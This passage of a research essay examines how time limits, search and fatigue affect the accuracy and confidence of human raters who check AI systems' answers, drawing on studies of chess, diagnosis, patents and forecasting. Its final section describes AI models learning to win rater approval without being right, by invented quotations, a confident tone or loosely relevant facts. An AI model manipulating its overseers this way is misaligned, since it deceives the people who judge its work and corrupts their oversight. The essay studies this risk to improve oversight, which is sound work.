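Time to think lets a judge do more with what she knows or has in front of her, but only new information can raise the level at which her speed-accuracy curve flattens. She can get that information if she has time to search.

One of the Fermi comparisons involved the weight of $600 in quarters. A person who knows that a quarter weighs a little under six grams can multiply by 2,400 to get the answer within a minute, and another minute helps her check the arithmetic. For someone who has no idea what a quarter weighs, four minutes of thinking improve a wild guess only slightly. Thinking can therefore help a great deal when a judge knows the relevant facts and needs time to combine them, but the benefit ends once she has done so.

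Readers in *QuALITY* had access to the information they needed and lacked only the time to find and connect it. The clinicians were in a similar position, because a physician on the research team had made sure the database held at least one relevant article for each question. Extra time is more useful under these conditions, but an overseer checking an AI system's answer can't count on them, because the document that would expose a mistake may be hard to find or may not exist.

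The best evidence that searching itself helps comes from an experiment that didn't vary the time limit. In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowd workers to one of three ways of rating how misleading a news article was. One group opened the article and rated it. A second group first had to search for evidence and paste in the best link they found, and a third reviewed links that the searchers had found. The searchers' average ratings came closest to those of a professional journalist. A panel of 16 or more searchers agreed with the journalist better than a panel of three other journalists did.

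Searching discouraged people, which weakens the comparison. About 41% of those assigned to plain rating passed the qualification stage, compared with 28% of those assigned to search, so the searchers who remained may have been more conscientious from the start.

The political statements in Evans and colleagues' study don't fit this explanation well, because people could search and still improved less than expected. This may be because the volunteers didn't have to search, whereas Resnick and colleagues' searchers had to submit a link and the clinicians had to use the search engine. Eight minutes may also have been too short. Ought estimated that a confident verdict on a claim like Mitt Romney's could take five hours, so the volunteers may not have had time to find most of the useful evidence at any stage of the experiment.

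Searching can also make people more credulous. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity*, found that searching online about a false news story raised belief in it by about 20%. The effect was concentrated among people whose search engines returned low-quality results. In *Testing the Effect of Information on Discerning the Veracity of News*, encouraging people to search increased belief in both true and false stories, which is a change in response bias and need not improve discrimination. Giving people the full article and its source, instead of only the headline and opening, helped them tell true stories from false ones. Developers may therefore gain more by giving raters good evidence directly than by giving them longer to browse.

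*Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (2025) found that crowd fact-checkers took less time per judgment when they were given summaries of the evidence instead of the full text. A rater who reads only a summary depends on the person or model that wrote it.

When time is short, people gather less information. In the economic games in *Information Prioritization Underpins the Flexible Expression of Social Preferences Under Time Constraints*, players could look up how much money each person would receive. Those dividing money looked up 2.17 pieces of information per decision under low time pressure and 1.39 under high pressure. These choices took one or two seconds, so the numbers don't apply to a rater with five minutes, but professionals who have hours also gather less information when time is short.

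### When the work takes hours

Patent examiners at the US Patent Office spend an average of 19 hours on an application, reading it, searching for earlier inventions and corresponding with the applicant. Frakes and Wasserman studied the effect of reducing that time in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* Each promotion to a higher pay grade cuts an examiner's hours per application by about 10–15%, so they followed individual examiners through their promotions, using data on more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012.

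With less time, examiners searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long because the examiner has to piece together several earlier sources. Cutting examination time roughly in half over a series of promotions raised the share of applications granted by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points. Promotions also bring experience and higher pay, but Frakes and Wasserman accounted for years of experience and compared these promotions with others that left examination time unchanged. The office also assigns applications within a technical field largely at random, so promoted examiners probably didn't just receive better ones.

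No one knows the right answer for every application, so a higher grant rate alone doesn't prove that the decisions got worse. But inventors who received US patents from the more hurried examiners were less likely to get patents for the same inventions in Europe and Japan, where the offices apply similar standards and spend more on each application. The rules require an examiner to grant a patent unless she can state a reason to refuse it, so missing objections for lack of time makes her more likely to grant it. Shorter reviews would have the same effect on an overseer who approves an AI system's work unless she finds a flaw, making her more lenient as well as less accurate.

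Some searches produce no answer in the first half-hour. In *K-BrowseComp* (2026), four Korean speakers searched the web for answers to 60 difficult questions about Korea, with 30 minutes for each question. In 44 cases they used the full time without finding an answer. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), another web-search test, discarded any question that one of three people could solve within 30 minutes. Other searchers, who had to persist for at least two hours before giving up, solved about 30% of comparably hard questions. A developer who tested only limits of five, fifteen and thirty minutes on such questions would conclude that extra time makes no difference.

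Complex technical work also starts slowly. In *PaperBench* (2025), eight people with doctoral training in machine learning tried to reproduce the results of research papers, and graders scored their progress at intervals. Scores rose slowly in the first few hours, perhaps because the participants were still trying to understand the paper. Although they were producing work rather than judging it, a reviewer would also need to understand the paper first.

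Other recent studies are weaker evidence on the value of time, usually because participants chose how long to take. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), people judging whether news was true were right 74.1% of the time when they took more than 34 seconds and 67.3% when they took less. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), where annotators checked an AI's suggestions, total time was almost uncorrelated with accuracy. *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning* did impose time pressure on emergency physicians and found no significant change in how often they named the expected diagnosis, but it had only 39 responses to a single case.

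Longer time limits also don't guarantee more searching. According to *What Litigators Can Teach the Patent Office About Pharmaceutical Patents* (2022), patent examiners who get more time for important applications copy and paste from their earlier cases instead of doing more work. The paper recommends sending important drug patents through a separate, more intensive review process rather than giving the same examiners more hours.

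## When does more time fail to help?

Professional chess players tend to find better moves when they decide quickly. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022), in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, analysed 80,359 moves from 1,592 tournament games between players of grandmaster strength. Each player had at least two hours per game to divide between moves as they liked. The researchers excluded each player's first fifteen moves, which players often know by heart, and compared the rest with the choices of Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human. Players chose Stockfish's move 56.5% of the time, and that share was about 2.3 percentage points lower for each extra minute they spent on a move.

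This doesn't mean that players would do better by hurrying. They think longer about hard positions, and they also make more mistakes in them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a player's chance of finding the best move looks like this:

| | After 1 minute | After 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Easy positions | 90% | 95% |
| Hard positions | 30% | 50% |

Suppose a chess player spends one minute on easy positions and five on hard ones, and gets 90% of her quick moves right but only 50% of her slow ones. Extra time still helps her in both kinds of position. If her coach saw these results and limited her to one minute per move, her accuracy in hard positions would drop from 50% to 30%.

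Sunde and colleagues tried to separate the effect of time from that of difficulty. They compared each player's moves only with the same player's other moves in the same game, so stronger players being faster can't explain the result. They also measured difficulty in two ways. A position counted as complex if Stockfish had to search many continuations, and as unclear if the best move was only slightly better than the second best. Players took longer over complex and unclear positions and found the best move less often. After the researchers adjusted for both measures and the time left on the clock, an extra minute was associated with a drop of 1.6 points instead of 2.3. Some of the remaining drop may also come from difficulty, because a position that a program evaluates easily can still confuse a person.

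The link between slow moves and mistakes fits the diffusion model, in which weak evidence makes answers both slower and less reliable. Thinking longer improves a player's choice in an unclear position, but that choice is still less reliable than a quick one in a clear position.

The time left on a player's clock is a better guide to what extra time is worth. Among moves that took equally long in similarly difficult positions, players with half an hour more left were about two percentage points more likely to find the best move. Zegners, Sunde and Strittmatter (2020), in *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*, also found that players did worse when they were short of time, even though their faster moves were better than their slower ones. But players run short partly because earlier positions were hard, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extra time either.

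Doctors show the same pattern as chess players. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* (Staal, Alsma and colleagues, 2021), 117 trainee doctors each diagnosed eight written cases. They averaged 115 seconds when they were right and 129 when they were wrong, and the difference held when the researchers compared right and wrong answers from the same doctor. Staal and colleagues concluded that researchers should revisit the idea that fast reasoning leads to diagnostic errors. But the doctors chose how long to take, and before learning which diagnoses were wrong, they rated the cases they had got wrong as more complex. The difficulty of the cases could therefore explain the whole difference.

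Assigning time limits at random avoids this problem. Hard cases are then about equally common under short and long limits, so a consistent difference in accuracy must come from the limits.

### Randomised studies of diagnosis

Experiments that hurried some doctors and not others have produced mixed results on whether hurry lowers accuracy. *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?* (Mason, Locke and colleagues, 2020) describes the first four experiments in this table. The last comes from *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*.

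| Doctors | How researchers hurried them | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | Made them feel they were falling behind | Less accurate |
| 25 | Varied the time for writing up a case they had watched on video | Worse with less time |
| 46 emergency physicians and 152 less experienced doctors | Gave them less time and asked them to imagine a busy emergency department | No significant difference |
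| 204 | Told them to be quick and showed a countdown | No significant difference |
| 39 emergency physicians | Gave them 62 seconds to read each case | No significant difference |

One likely reason for the conflict is that the kind of time pressure differed. A doctor who thinks she is falling behind has something to worry about besides the patient, while a doctor with a countdown may just read faster. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* describes a procedure that convinced trainee doctors they were under increasing pressure to finish. If stress causes the harm, a calm rater with a short limit might do better than an anxious one with a longer limit. However, the evidence that feeling behind lowers accuracy comes from only 42 doctors.

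The same time limit also puts more pressure on some people than on others. As *Do nurses reason 'adaptively' in time limited situations* points out, a nurse who normally decides quickly may hardly notice a deadline that rushes her colleague. An experiment that gives everyone the same deadline can therefore put pressure on only some of its participants.

Expertise probably matters too, since emergency physicians make fast decisions every day. But it can't be the whole explanation, because most of the doctors in the 198-person experiment were less experienced, and hurrying still made no significant difference.

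More time also makes little difference in some cases. In the experiment with 39 emergency physicians, 82% recognised a blood clot in the lungs, but only 9% recognised a rarer lung disease in a second case. Almost nobody knew the second diagnosis, so a longer limit could hardly have helped. The experiment was also too small to rule out a substantial loss of accuracy under time pressure. With about twenty doctors in each group, even a drop from 90% to 70% would usually not be statistically significant.

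Time pressure may still have changed how the doctors in that experiment ranked the possible diagnoses, even if it didn't change which ones they thought of. Each doctor listed three, and among those who listed the blood clot, the odds of putting it first were an estimated 13 times as high for the hurried doctors. The data were consistent with anything from 1.4 to 121 times.

The experiments that found no loss involved far more doctors than those that found one, so doctors reading a short written case can probably work somewhat faster without much harm. These cases give the doctor the patient's symptoms and test results. The clinicians studied by van der Vegt and colleagues had more to gain from extra time, because their first answers were about as accurate as guesses among three options and they then had to search for evidence. An overseer who has to find the evidence herself is more like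 those clinicians.

### Answering the same question twice

Researchers have also tested what people do with extra time once they have a first answer. In a popular account of human reasoning, intuition quickly suggests a tempting wrong answer and slower deliberation corrects it. The standard example is a puzzle about the price of a ball. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents.

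Psychologists test this account with the two-response method. People give the first answer that comes to mind, then see the problem again and take as long as they like to give a final answer. To prevent careful thought at the first stage, researchers usually set a short deadline, give people something to remember, or both. In *Adieu Bias*, people memorised a pattern of four dots in a three-by-three grid, then had three seconds to answer each problem. The problems asked which group a person belonged to, when the person's description suggested one group and the group sizes suggested another.

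*Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) reviews experiments on many classic puzzles and reports that people who ended up right had often been right from the start. This suggests that deliberation does not usually work by correcting intuition. *Fast logic?* (Bago and De Neys, 2017) found that people gave these early correct answers quickly and with high confidence. *Single-Heuristic Reasoning* (Valerjev and Dujmović, 2023) summarises the research more strongly, stating that the vast majority of correct answers after rethinking did not come from a change of mind.

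The same happens when people judge moral dilemmas, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one person to save five. According to De Neys, people who accept the sacrifice after reflection had usually already accepted it in their first answer.

This finding is compatible with reflection being useful. Suppose that 60 people in 100 are right at once and 30 more correct themselves later. Reflection has then raised accuracy from 60% to 90%, even though two-thirds of those who end up right were right at the start. To judge the value of time, one also has to know how much accuracy changes.

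Limiting deliberation seems to reduce accuracy on classic puzzles only modestly. De Neys cites a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll in which accuracy fell from 62% to 52%. That loss matters, but it is much smaller than one would expect if correct answers depended on slow reasoning.

Prior knowledge seems to explain much of the rest. Valerjev and Dujmović discuss the idea that practice with quantities and probabilities makes the right answer come to mind quickly. A statistician may see at once that a 1-in-10 chance of drawing a winning ticket is better than a 9-in-100 chance, while someone else is drawn to the nine winning tickets. If so, a developer may gain more by choosing or training raters who know the relevant method than by giving untrained raters another minute.

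Reflection still corrects some answers, especially those that people doubt. In Bago and De Neys's experiments, as summarized in The Psychologist, people who were less confident in their first answer were more likely to reflect for longer and to change it. De Neys notes that deliberation is the only option when a problem is so unfamiliar that no answer comes to mind. Many of an overseer's questions are like this, such as whether line 340 of a program handles an empty file correctly.

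The method has a limit of its own, which is that researchers can't be sure people do no deliberate thinking in a few seconds. De Neys points out that no particular number of seconds separates intuition from deliberation. This matters for theories of the mind, but less for oversight, where a correct three-second answer is useful however the rater reached it. The puzzles' shortness is a bigger obstacle to applying the results. They contain everything a person needs in a few sentences, while an overseer may have to read for ten minutes before she can have a first answer at all. (Researchers have also used the method with false news headlines, which bear more directly on whether hurry makes people easier to mislead.)

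### Can more thinking make an answer worse?

People can also think for a long time and still get the bat-and-ball puzzle wrong. Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues (2017), in *Slower is not always better*, timed 391 students on that puzzle and two similar ones, and found only a weak correlation between time and accuracy. On two of the three puzzles, people who gave the tempting wrong answer took about as long as those who gave the right one.

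Stupple and colleagues suggest why the link between time and accuracy is so weak. Students who are good at arithmetic may be both fast and right, while others try hard but don't know how to set up the sum. Some may also spend the time finding reasons for the wrong answer they thought of first. Similarly, a rater who likes an AI system's wrong answer could spend five extra minutes collecting points in its favour and still make the same mistake.

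A stronger claim is that thinking beyond a certain point makes decisions worse. Sunde and colleagues mention an experiment by Gill and Prowse in which people repeatedly played a number-guessing game. When players thought for longer than they usually did in similar situations, they made worse choices. But the players chose their own thinking times, so they may have spent longer on the choices that confused them, as in chess.

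The best-known version of the claim avoids this problem because researchers decided who would deliberate. In experiments published in 2004 and 2006, Dijksterhuis and colleagues had people read many facts about several cars, apartments or possible roommates. Some then thought carefully about which option was best, while others did an unrelated task. The distracted group chose better in some of the experiments. Dijksterhuis proposed that distraction helps by letting the unconscious mind work on the choice, and that it can handle far more information than conscious thought. In six experiments that supported the theory, 62% of the distracted people picked the best option, compared with 31% of those who had deliberated.

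Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, repeated the test with 399 students under conditions that the theory's supporters had said favoured the effect. Students saw twelve facts about each of four cars or apartments, for two and a half seconds per fact. The best option had nine desirable features, two others had six, and the worst had three. Students deliberated before one choice and did a word-search puzzle for three minutes before the other. They picked the best option 58.2% of the time after deliberating and 61.9% after the puzzle, but the difference was not significant.

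The researchers also combined 61 results from comparable experiments. On average, distraction improved choices by 0.15 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant effect. However, the significant benefits came from small studies, and too few studies of that size had results in the other direction, which suggests that unfavourable results went unpublished. After a standard correction added ten estimated missing results, the average benefit fell to 0.018 standard deviations and was no longer significant.

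Other attempts to reproduce the unconscious thought effect have had mixed results. Nieuwenstein and van Rijn (2012), in *The unconscious thought advantage*, had already failed to reproduce it in several smaller experiments. Vadillo, Kostopoulou and Shanks (2015), in *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect*, found no significant benefit for medical decisions. But Steindorf, Rummel and Boywitt (2021), in *A Fresh Look at the Unconscious Thought Effect*, observed the effect in two of three experiments with 822 people altogether. In an experiment in *Not Merely Experiential*, distracted people judged possible roommates better but didn't choose better ones. The evidence is too weak to justify telling overseers to do a distracting task, such as a crossword, instead of thinking.

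Still, more time to deliberate didn't significantly improve choices in the large replication either. Some students had to deliberate for three minutes, while others could stop when they liked and took 23 seconds on average. The three-minute group chose correctly 59.4% of the time and the self-paced group 56.9%. Students could see the names and pictures of the options while they thought, but the 48 facts were no longer on screen, so they had to rely on memory. They may have become as accurate as they could within half a minute. A rater who has to judge a long conversation from memory may be in the same position, and a button that reopens the conversation could help her more than extra time.

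### The hundredth judgment

Short-horizon overseers usually make many judgments in a row, and the later ones can differ from the earlier ones even if the time limit never changes. Fysh and Bindemann (2017) studied this in *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, using a task like passport control. Eighty students judged whether each of 200 pairs of photographs showed the same person. Only 15 pairs showed two different people, and the students knew that mismatches would be less common.

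The students worked through five blocks of 40 pairs, with average time targets ranging from two to ten seconds per pair. Fysh and Bindemann had some students start with the longest target and others with the shortest, to separate the effect of a tight target from the effect of having already judged many pairs.

| | First 40 pairs | Last 40 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same-person pairs judged correctly | 66% | 81% |
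| Different-person pairs judged correctly | 74% | 53% |
| All pairs judged correctly | 67% | 79% |

The last row follows from the other two, because 37 of the 40 pairs in each block showed the same person. By the end, students missed nearly half of the mismatches, but their overall accuracy had risen by 12 points because they had become more inclined to say "same person", which was usually the right answer. Their ability to tell matches from mismatches, measured by d′, didn't change significantly, so the shift was mainly in response bias.

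An overseer who reviews hundreds of mostly harmless actions by an AI agent could drift towards approval in the same way. A developer who tracked only her overall accuracy would think she was improving, even though she was letting more harmful actions through.

Fysh and Bindemann conclude that the cause is still unclear. They cite work in which regular rest breaks did not stop people from getting worse at spotting mismatches, which suggests that tiredness may not be the cause. The students could have learned that mismatches were rare and adjusted sensibly, but a similar bias appeared in an earlier experiment, also cited in the paper, where half the pairs were mismatches. In a second experiment with 60 students, the bias towards "same person" appeared again, although the fall in detected mismatches, from 63% to 54%, was not significant by itself. Chess players may tire too. Zegners and colleagues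 found that as a game went on, players became less likely to improve on the choices of a chess program of roughly human strength.

Time pressure had a smaller effect than the number of pairs already judged. Students' discrimination was worse with targets of two or four seconds than with ten, but the four-second target raised the error rate by only about 7 percentage points. A longer target probably wouldn't have helped most students much, because they took about three seconds per pair when an average of eight was available.

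## Do hurried judges know how unsure they should be?

Hurried raters tend to make more mistakes, but their verdicts are still useful if they know which ones to doubt. Suppose a rater calls an AI system's claim true after one minute and marks her verdict "60% sure". A developer can give that verdict little weight, or pass the claim to someone with more time. If she marks it "90% sure" when such verdicts are right only 60% of the time, the developer can't distinguish it from a verdict with a 90% chance of being right.

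Whether judges know how unsure they should be matters most when verdicts conflict. If raters' errors are unrelated, one verdict from someone who is right 90% of the time should outweigh five opposing verdicts from people who are each right 60% of the time, because the odds are 9 to 1 on one side and about 7.6 to 1 on the other. One rater who wrongly claims to be 90% sure could therefore overrule five who correctly say they are 60% sure.

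### The Brier score

The usual measure of how good people's stated probabilities are is the Brier score, which is the average of the squared penalties that Evans and colleagues gave their volunteers. For a rater who states how likely her own verdict is to be right, it is

Brier score = average of (c − y)²

where c is her stated confidence and y is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Baranski and Petrusic (1994), in *The calibration and resolution of confidence in perceptual judgments*, set out a standard way to split the score into parts:

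Brier score = a(1 − a) + calibration error − resolution

- a is the share of her verdicts that are right. The term a(1 − a) is largest, at 0.25, when she is right half the time.
- Calibration error measures how poor her calibration is. To calculate it, one groups the verdicts by stated confidence, squares the gap between confidence and the share right in each group, and averages the squares, counting larger groups more.
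- Resolution is the degree to which her confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. The calculation is the same, except that the gap is between the share right in each group and her overall share, a.

Suppose four raters check the same 40 claims, half of them true and half false.

| Rater | Right | Stated confidence | a(1 − a) | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
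| Ann | 60% | 60% every time | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Beth | 60% | 90% every time | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Cara | 60% | 90% on 10 claims, 50% on 30 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Dina | 85% | 85% every time | 0.13 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |

Beth's confidence ratings are worse than useless, because she would get a better score, 0.25, by saying 50% every time. Cara is no more accurate than Ann, but she is right on 9 of the 10 claims she marks 90% and on 15 of the 30 she marks 50%. A developer can use Cara's ratings to decide which of her verdicts to rely on, but can learn from Ann's only how much to trust her in general.

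Treating Beth's "90%" as 60% would bring her score down to Ann's 0.24 but not to Cara's 0.21, because Beth gives her good and bad verdicts the same rating. The adjustment may also stop working if the developer changes the time limit. If Beth's accuracy falls to 55% under a tighter limit and she still says 90%, treating that as 60% would still overstate her accuracy.

### Confidence under a deadline

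Gonthier (2023), in *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?*, tested whether people become less confident when hurrying makes them less accurate. He randomly assigned 295 students to solve 18 of Raven's matrices in 10 minutes, in 20 minutes or with no time limit. After each puzzle, the students rated how likely their answer was to be right.

| Time limit | Right | Average confidence |
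|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 63% |
| 20 minutes | 51% | 56% |
| 10 minutes | 47% | 52% |

Confidence fell about as much as accuracy, so the students were about five points overconfident whatever the time limit. Their confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones about equally well. Gonthier calculated the correlation between confidence and being right for each student. The average was 0.47 with no limit, 0.44 with 20 minutes and 0.43 with 10, and the differences were not significant.

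Much of the lost accuracy came from feeling rushed rather than running out of time. Students with a 20-minute limit finished in about ten minutes on average, yet they were less accurate than students with no limit, even when both had spent equally long on the same puzzle.

The students had to rush each puzzle, but they were not timed when they then answered two questions about their method and rated their confidence. The experiment therefore can't show how well people rate their confidence when they have to rush the rating too. A developer could copy the procedure by timing raters' verdicts but not their confidence ratings.

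Baranski and Petrusic found a less reassuring result with a much tighter deadline. Ten graduate students judged which of two lines on a screen was nearer to or farther from a central marker. Five had 450 milliseconds to answer and lost money when they were late, while the other five had no deadline and earned money for accuracy. Everyone rated their confidence without a time limit and then learned whether they had been right.

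| | Right | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline, all pairs | 77.0% | 81.5% |
| No deadline, all pairs | 91.5% | 86.2% |
| Deadline, hardest pairs | 61.7% | 74.7% |
| No deadline, hardest pairs | 79.6% | 78.3% |

The deadline lowered the students' accuracy by 14.5 points but did not reliably change their confidence. On the hardest pairs, students with the deadline were 13 points overconfident, while those without one were slightly underconfident.

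The deadline may have caused overconfidence simply by making the task harder. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, even without time pressure. In a second experiment without a deadline, students got 59% of the hardest pairs right, but their average confidence was between 76% and 82%. If the same happens in oversight, hurried raters will be most overconfident on the hardest questions, where a developer most needs to know that the raters' judgments are uncertain.

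It is less clear why confidence fell in Gonthier's experiment and not in this one. With five students in each group, Baranski and Petrusic could easily have missed a modest drop. They also cite the idea that people fit the confidence scale to their circumstances, so that someone who always works fast comes to use "90%" for answers that feel secure by her own standards. In earlier research, confidence fell reliably only when the same people switched between working fast and carefully within a session. But confidence fell in Gonthier's experiment even though the students didn't switch, so switching can't always be necessary.

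The confidence of the students with a deadline separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly, with an average resolution of 0.024 against 0.008 for the students without a deadline. (According to the paper's abstract, resolution worsens as demands for speed increase, but it improved in this experiment, the only one with a deadline.) When students with a deadline said they were guessing, they were right almost exactly half the time.

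This isn't good evidence that hurry improves self-knowledge. Students without a deadline made few mistakes, so their confidence ratings had few wrong answers to separate from right ones. The groups' average resolution was much closer, at 17% and 13%, when measured as a share of the highest possible at each group's accuracy. Feedback probably also helped the students with a deadline, who often learned that they had been wrong. In the second experiment, such feedback improved resolution without improving calibration.

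The table also leaves out answers that students thought were probably wrong, which they marked with a confidence below 50%. Students with a deadline did this on nearly a fifth of trials, compared with about 2% for the others. They were usually right to suspect a mistake, though they overestimated how likely it was. A rating form that lets hurried raters take back a verdict could therefore catch some of their errors with almost no extra effort.

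### What happens after the choice

People may notice such mistakes because they keep weighing the evidence after they answer. *Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions* (Calder-Travis, Charles and colleagues, 2024) explains why the diffusion model needs an addition like this to account for confidence. In the basic model, a person answers when her running total of evidence reaches a threshold, so the evidence for her answer is equally strong every time. She should then be equally confident in all her answers, but people's confidence varies from one answer to the next.

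In the two-stage account, evidence keeps accumulating after the choice, and the person bases her confidence on the later total. Lee, Daunizeau and Pezzulo (2023), in *Evidence or Confidence*, describe a widely cited version by Pleskac and Busemeyer. The new evidence still supports the right answer on average. If she chose correctly, it tends to strengthen the case for her choice. If she chose wrongly, it tends to weaken it. As with a timed choice, the separation between the two cases grows with the square root of time:

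separation between right and wrong answers = 2(A/c)√s

where A and c are the drift and the noise, as before, and s is the time between the choice and the confidence rating. The formula measures separation in standard deviations and assumes that evidence arrives as fast after the choice as before it. With A = 0.5 and c = 1, as in the earlier examples, it gives these results:

| Time after the choice | Chance that a right answer gets a higher rating than a wrong one |
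|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 64% |
| 1 | 76% |
| 4 | 92% |

A person with a threshold of 1 takes 0.9 units of time to choose. A pause of about that length would make her confidence considerably more informative, and the earliest part of the pause would help most.

The account also explains how hurrying can make people seem better at judging their own accuracy. In *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition* (2022), Desender, Vermeylen and Verguts asked 32 people whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right and how confident they were. Participants were told to focus on speed in some blocks of trials and on accuracy in others. The speed instruction reduced average accuracy from 78.8% to 76.2% and confidence from 4.65 to 4.55 on a six-point scale.

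They then calculated the M-ratio, a popular measure of self-knowledge. It compares how well a person's confidence separates her right answers from her wrong ones with how well she tells the options apart. A value of 1 means her confidence reflected all the evidence behind her choices. The M-ratio rose from 0.51 when people focused on accuracy to 0.74 when they focused on speed.

Desender and colleagues argue that this rise doesn't reflect better self-knowledge. Many hasty mistakes come from a brief run of misleading evidence, and the evidence that arrives next often exposes them. Mistakes made after careful thought are harder to notice. When the researchers instead estimated how strongly evidence accumulated after the choice, relative to before it, they found no significant difference between fast and careful blocks. The M-ratio was also related to caution in four further datasets, covering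 430 people who had received no instructions about speed. A developer who used it to compare a careless team with a careful one could conclude that the careless team knew itself better, when its mistakes were only easier to notice.

The two-stage account suggests asking raters for their verdict first and their confidence a little later, with the AI's answer still on screen. People in Desender and colleagues' experiment typically rated their confidence about a third of a second after choosing, so even a short pause would be long by comparison. But the account comes from tasks that take about a second, and a rater who has spent five minutes on a long answer may need more than a short pause to reconsider it.

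Researchers also disagree about how much of a person's confidence forms after the choice. *Post choice information integration* (2015) contrasts the two-stage account with single-stage theories, in which confidence comes from the same information as the choice. Lee and colleagues propose that people track their confidence while deciding and answer when it reaches a target, which they lower as time passes. If so, a hurried rater would already know that she had settled for less confidence, and she would learn less from pausing before she reports it. But Lee and colleagues accept that later evidence can change the confidence she reports.

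Confidence also depends on how long the choice took. Calder-Travis and colleagues give the example of one person who gathers ten units of evidence in one second and another who takes two seconds to gather the same amount. The slower person is probably facing a harder question, so she should be less sure. In their results, people seemed to lower their confidence for slow answers, though not by exactly the right amount for the task.

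The link between speed and confidence can therefore reverse, much like the link between speed and accuracy in chess. Under a fixed time limit, a rater's slow answers tend to be her less confident ones. But if a developer asks her to be more careful, she may become both slower and more confident on average, because she gathers more evidence before answering.

### Learning more without knowing better

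Over longer periods, people can gain information that makes them more confident but no more accurate. Confidence usually follows accuracy, at least in visual judgments. *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making* (Rahnev, 2026) describes exceptions as rare and often moderate in size. One known cause is how easy something is to process. For example, people are more confident that they will remember words in large print, although print size barely affects recall. In another study that Rahnev reviews, people with a richer mental picture of someone predicted that person's questionnaire answers more confidently but no more accurately.

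The psychologist Stuart Oskamp found a similar problem in clinical judgment in 1965. Psychologists usually become much more confident between first approaching a case and writing their report, and Oskamp tested whether this confidence was justified. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) summarises his result: psychologists who learned more about patients' lives grew more confident in their diagnoses without a matching gain in accuracy. Someone who saw only their confidence would have thought that the extra reading had helped.

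Moore and colleagues' own forecasters did much better. The researchers analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people in a tournament funded by the US government. Over three years, the forecasters gave probabilities for 344 questions, such as whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by a certain date. They could update their forecasts as often as they liked until a question closed, and most spent several hours a week on the work.

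Participants in Moore and colleagues' study were 65.4% confident on average and right 63.3% of the time. Their average confidence rose from 59.0% in the first month to 76.4% in the last, while their accuracy rose from 57.0% to 76.1%. Those months covered different questions, so Moore and colleagues also followed each question towards its closing date. Confidence and accuracy rose together as that date approached, with confidence staying slightly too high throughout.

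The forecasters were worst calibrated when they were certain. Forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time, but those made with 100% confidence came true only 84% of the time. Extremely confident forecasts were especially unreliable soon after a question opened, when forecasters had the least information. A developer might therefore treat "certain" from a hurried rater as a warning, at least until checked answers show that the rater is usually right when certain.

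The forecasters' new information was probably more relevant to the answer than the information Oskamp's psychologists received. If forecasters are predicting whether something will happen by 30 September and it hasn't happened by 25 September, the passage of time alone makes "no" more likely. Facts about a patient's childhood can make a diagnosis feel better supported without helping a psychologist choose between it and the alternatives. Because the tournament's questions became easier as their closing dates approached, its results are limited evidence about the effect of deliberation time. Someone who thought for the same number of weeks without following the news might not have improved at all.

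The forecasters also worked under conditions that encouraged honest probabilities. They had to give a probability for every possible outcome. They knew that Moore and colleagues would grade them with the Brier score, which rewards people for stating what they believe, and they saw their updated scores and rankings as questions closed. According to *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, plenty of practice with immediate, clear feedback can reduce overconfidence, but everyday life rarely provides such feedback. In an earlier long-term survey by Philip Tetlock, political experts who also predicted world events, but without these advantages, were persistently overconfident.

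Feedback can't fully explain the forecasters' calibration, though. They were only two points overconfident in the first month, before they had received much feedback, and those with two or three years' experience were about as well calibrated as those with one. Whether forecasters rated themselves experts on a question also made little difference.

Moore and colleagues randomly assigned some forecasters to an hour of online training before they began. It included a warning about overconfidence and a test of how well they could judge their own answers. The training reduced overconfidence from 4.3 points to 2.0 among people working alone, and from 2.8 points to 0.7 among people who discussed questions in online teams. The benefit lasted through the forecasting year, so an hour of similar training could be worthwhile for raters who will make thousands of judgments.

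What an overseer does with extra time partly determines whether she resembles the forecasters or the psychologists. If she opens a cited study and finds that it contradicts the AI's claim, she has good reason to change both her verdict and her confidence. But she may only feel better informed after reading ten more pages of background that would be true whether the claim was right or wrong. A developer could test whether extra time raises accuracy as much as confidence by recording raters' verdicts and confidence after five minutes and again after an hour, on questions with known answers.

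## Are hurried judges easier to manipulate?

Training rewards an AI model for whatever raters approve, so the model can learn to produce answers that win approval without being right, even if no developer wants this. A patient's symptoms can also mislead a doctor, but nobody has optimised them to do so. Answers that win approval this way manipulate a rater if they influence her verdict by means other than making the truth easier to see. An invented quotation, a confident tone or many loosely relevant facts can all do this.

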